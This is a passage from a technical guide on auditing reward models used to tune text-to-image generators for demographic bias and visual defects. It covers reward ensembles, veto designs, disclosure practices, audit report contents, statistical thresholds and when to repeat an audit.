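A developer can cover a blind spot by adding another reward. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

An automatic procedure collected images that the model had misjudged, used them to rewrite the question, and kept the versions that worked best. The model itself wasn't retrained. The resulting question directs the model to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

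ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 defect pairs and wrong on 39, with two ties, for an accuracy of 0.80. The tuning used about 200 labelled images, and neither the paper nor its supplement states whether these were separate from the test pairs. If they overlapped, 0.80 is too high, though perhaps not by much, because the procedure tuned only the wording of a question. Testing ArtifactReward on a new set of labelled pairs would show whether the figure is inflated.

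The effect on tuned generators is better evidence. The table compares versions of Janus-Pro that Hong and colleagues tuned on HPS alone and on HPS plus ArtifactReward.

| Measure | 1B: HPS alone | 1B: with ArtifactReward | 7B: HPS alone | 7B: with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE prompt match | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| WISE realism | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| WISE aesthetics | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
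| EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.07 |

HPS alone had lowered the larger model's realism below the base model's 0.55. Adding ArtifactReward raised it above 0.55 but lowered the aesthetic score. Part of that drop may be welcome, since HPS had encouraged oversaturated colours.

Automatic judges produced all these scores, so people should still count the defects before and after. ArtifactReward's question also leaves out the user's prompt, so the auditor should check that it doesn't penalize a six-fingered alien or a damaged old photograph when the user asked for one.

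### Combining rewards

Averaging several rewards helps when their faults differ. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector, the measures improved more steadily, but the oversaturated colours and distorted objects remained.

If the rewards share a bias, averaging them can increase it relative to the spread of the scores. Suppose two standardised rewards score White-looking doctors higher by 0.4 and 0.3, and are otherwise unrelated. The average gap is 0.35, but averaging also reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.71, so the gap becomes 0.49 standard deviations. Best-of-N and GRPO respond to the gap relative to the spread, so the ensemble could have a larger effect on who appears in the images than either reward alone. An auditor should test the combined score, with the weights used in training, as well as each reward separately.

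Developers can also average the weights of tuned generators, as Ban and colleagues did with their two tuned versions of FLUX.2-dev. The averaged version won 66.0% of comparisons with the base model, slightly more than either version alone. On the prompts where both versions had clearly lost, it won only 30%, so averaging did little for their shared failures.

Other rewards should apply only to some prompts. Ban and colleagues used a checklist to discourage unwanted additions. When they applied it to every prompt, the generator over-corrected, and in one published example the background became a flat white field. The table shows the gain from limiting the checklist to prompts their classifier labelled strict.

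| Preference reward | Judge | Win rate, checklist always on | Win rate, strict prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| Arena | GPT-5.4 | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| PickScore | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.0% | 58.1% |
| PickScore | GPT-5.4 | 49.9% | 61.1% |

The restriction helped in every comparison, though barely in one. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the classifier's answers, and they agreed with it 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. A similar error rate would matter a lot for a demographic correction, because a request for a female doctor could get the correction meant for "a photo of a doctor".

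Ban and colleagues also used their detectors for garbled text and photographic drift as a veto. If a detector finds its target fault in an image, a preference score of +1.5 becomes zero, while a score of −0.8 stays the same. An image without that fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn a reward just by passing the detector's check. With the Arena reward, the veto led to a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when the team added the detectors' results as an ordinary reward.

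A veto wouldn't work for demographic drift, because a single picture of a White doctor isn't a fault. Drift appears only across many pictures, so correcting it requires either a reward without the bias or one that scores the whole batch.

### What developers publish about their rewards

An outside auditor first needs to know whether a preference reward belongs in the inventory, and public documents often leave this out. Mannering and colleagues checked the release documents of the 18 open-weight models on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard in August 2026. Ten described some form of preference tuning and three had none. For the other five, including FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, they couldn't tell. The check didn't cover whether developers had tested their rewards for bias.

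Ban and colleagues, most of whom work at Arena, disclose much more about their reward. They give the dates and number of the votes, the underlying model and the method of combining scores. As a precaution, they randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images during the reward's training so that the score would depend less on these properties. This might weaken a racial bias that works through lighting, but the paper's main text reports no test for demographic bias, so readers can't tell from it whether the precaution had that effect.

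*ReCAST* (2026), a research paper on reward-based training, has a useful format for the inventory. One table lists each reward model's architecture, checkpoint, output range and role (training or held-out evaluation). The paper also gives the calculation for each training reward and specifies that its CLIP score is the plain cosine similarity. The same detail in the noise-optimisation audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues would settle the doubt about CLIP's weight there.

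### What the audit report should state

A reader should be able to use the report to repeat the main test and see what the test left out. This example entry is invented and covers one reward in one product.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward and version | PickScore, public checkpoint, original scale |
| Uses | Fine-tuning for 200 steps; best of 4 at generation |
| Correction | None |
| Main comparison, fixed in advance | Share of women in 40 occupation prompts, product against base model |
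| Tolerance and reason | 5 percentage points, agreed with the product's owner before testing |
| Other tests | Matched images, defect pairs, skin exposure, prompts that name a group |
| Held-out reward | ImageReward |
| Check on the classifier | Three people labelled 600 images without knowing their source |
| Not tested | Non-binary people, disabled people, prompts in languages other than English |

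The report should give the result for each prompt as well as the average, and include the tests that found nothing. If the sample for a group was too small, the report should mark that group as untested rather than as showing no difference.

The verdict should account for statistical uncertainty. Suppose the auditor compares 1,000 independent pairs of pictures, with both pictures in each pair made from the same noise. In 9% of the pairs a woman becomes a man, and in 3% a man becomes a woman. The share of women has fallen by 6 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.1. If the tolerance is 5 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval includes it. With 5,000 pairs and the same rates, the interval would run from 5.1 to 6.9 and the product would fail. A developer who can treat "inconclusive" as a pass has a reason to keep the sample small, so the release rule should require more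 images or a restricted release when the result is inconclusive.

### Restricting, retraining or replacing a reward

The right response depends on where the problem appears and what causes it.

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| People change only under strong optimisation | Release with weaker optimisation |
| The reward is biased on people but sound on other subjects | Switch it off for prompts about people |
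| The bias comes from the ratings or the instructions | Collect new ratings and retrain |
| The reward misses defects or overrides explicit requests | Add a dedicated reward or replace the model |
| Pictures become more sexual than the user asked for | Hold the release until a corrected version passes |

For fine-tuning with a KL penalty, the tilting formula gives a first estimate of how large the penalty weight β must be. Suppose 70% of the people in the base model's pictures are men, the tolerance is 5 points, and the reward is 0.1 higher for the generator's pictures of men than for its pictures of women. The odds may rise from 2.33 to at most 3, which is a factor of 1.29, or 0.25 in log odds. β must therefore be at least 0.1 / 0.25, or 0.4. Actual training can depart from the formula, so the auditor still has to measure the tuned generator. Another option is to stop at an earlier checkpoint,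 which may give up little if the held-out reward has already levelled off.

Retraining the reward model makes sense when the developer controls the ratings and knows what went wrong in them. It is slow, and the new model needs the full set of tests because new raters can have different preferences. Adjusting the reward after training is quicker and may be adequate if the reward is used only to select images.

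Replacing a reward model can fix one fault but introduce another. A developer might switch from HPS to ImageReward because it handles defects and attractiveness better, but ImageReward turned most non-White faces White under noise optimisation. PickScore has smaller racial gaps but the largest effect on sexual content. The developer should run the same tests on every candidate and compare the results for the prompts that the product receives.

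### When to repeat the audit

An audit applies to a particular reward, generator and strength of optimisation. The developer should repeat at least the main comparison when any of these changes:

- The reward model, even by a minor version, since HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 have very different gender biases.
- The base model or the tuned checkpoint.
- The value of N, β, the number of training steps or the weights in an ensemble.
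- The prompt enhancer.
- The use of the reward, for example when a team starts tuning on a score that it had kept for benchmarking.
- The users, if the product enters a country or language that the tests left out.

A reward model can drift under the same name when its developer regularly retrains it on new votes, and a supplier may update a model behind an interface without announcing it. To catch such changes, the auditor can score a fixed set of matched images and defect pairs every month, which takes minutes. A shift in the score gaps is a reason to run the full comparison. User complaints are also a reason, especially complaints that the product ignores a requested race, age or appearance, because the people who asked for it are the first to notice.
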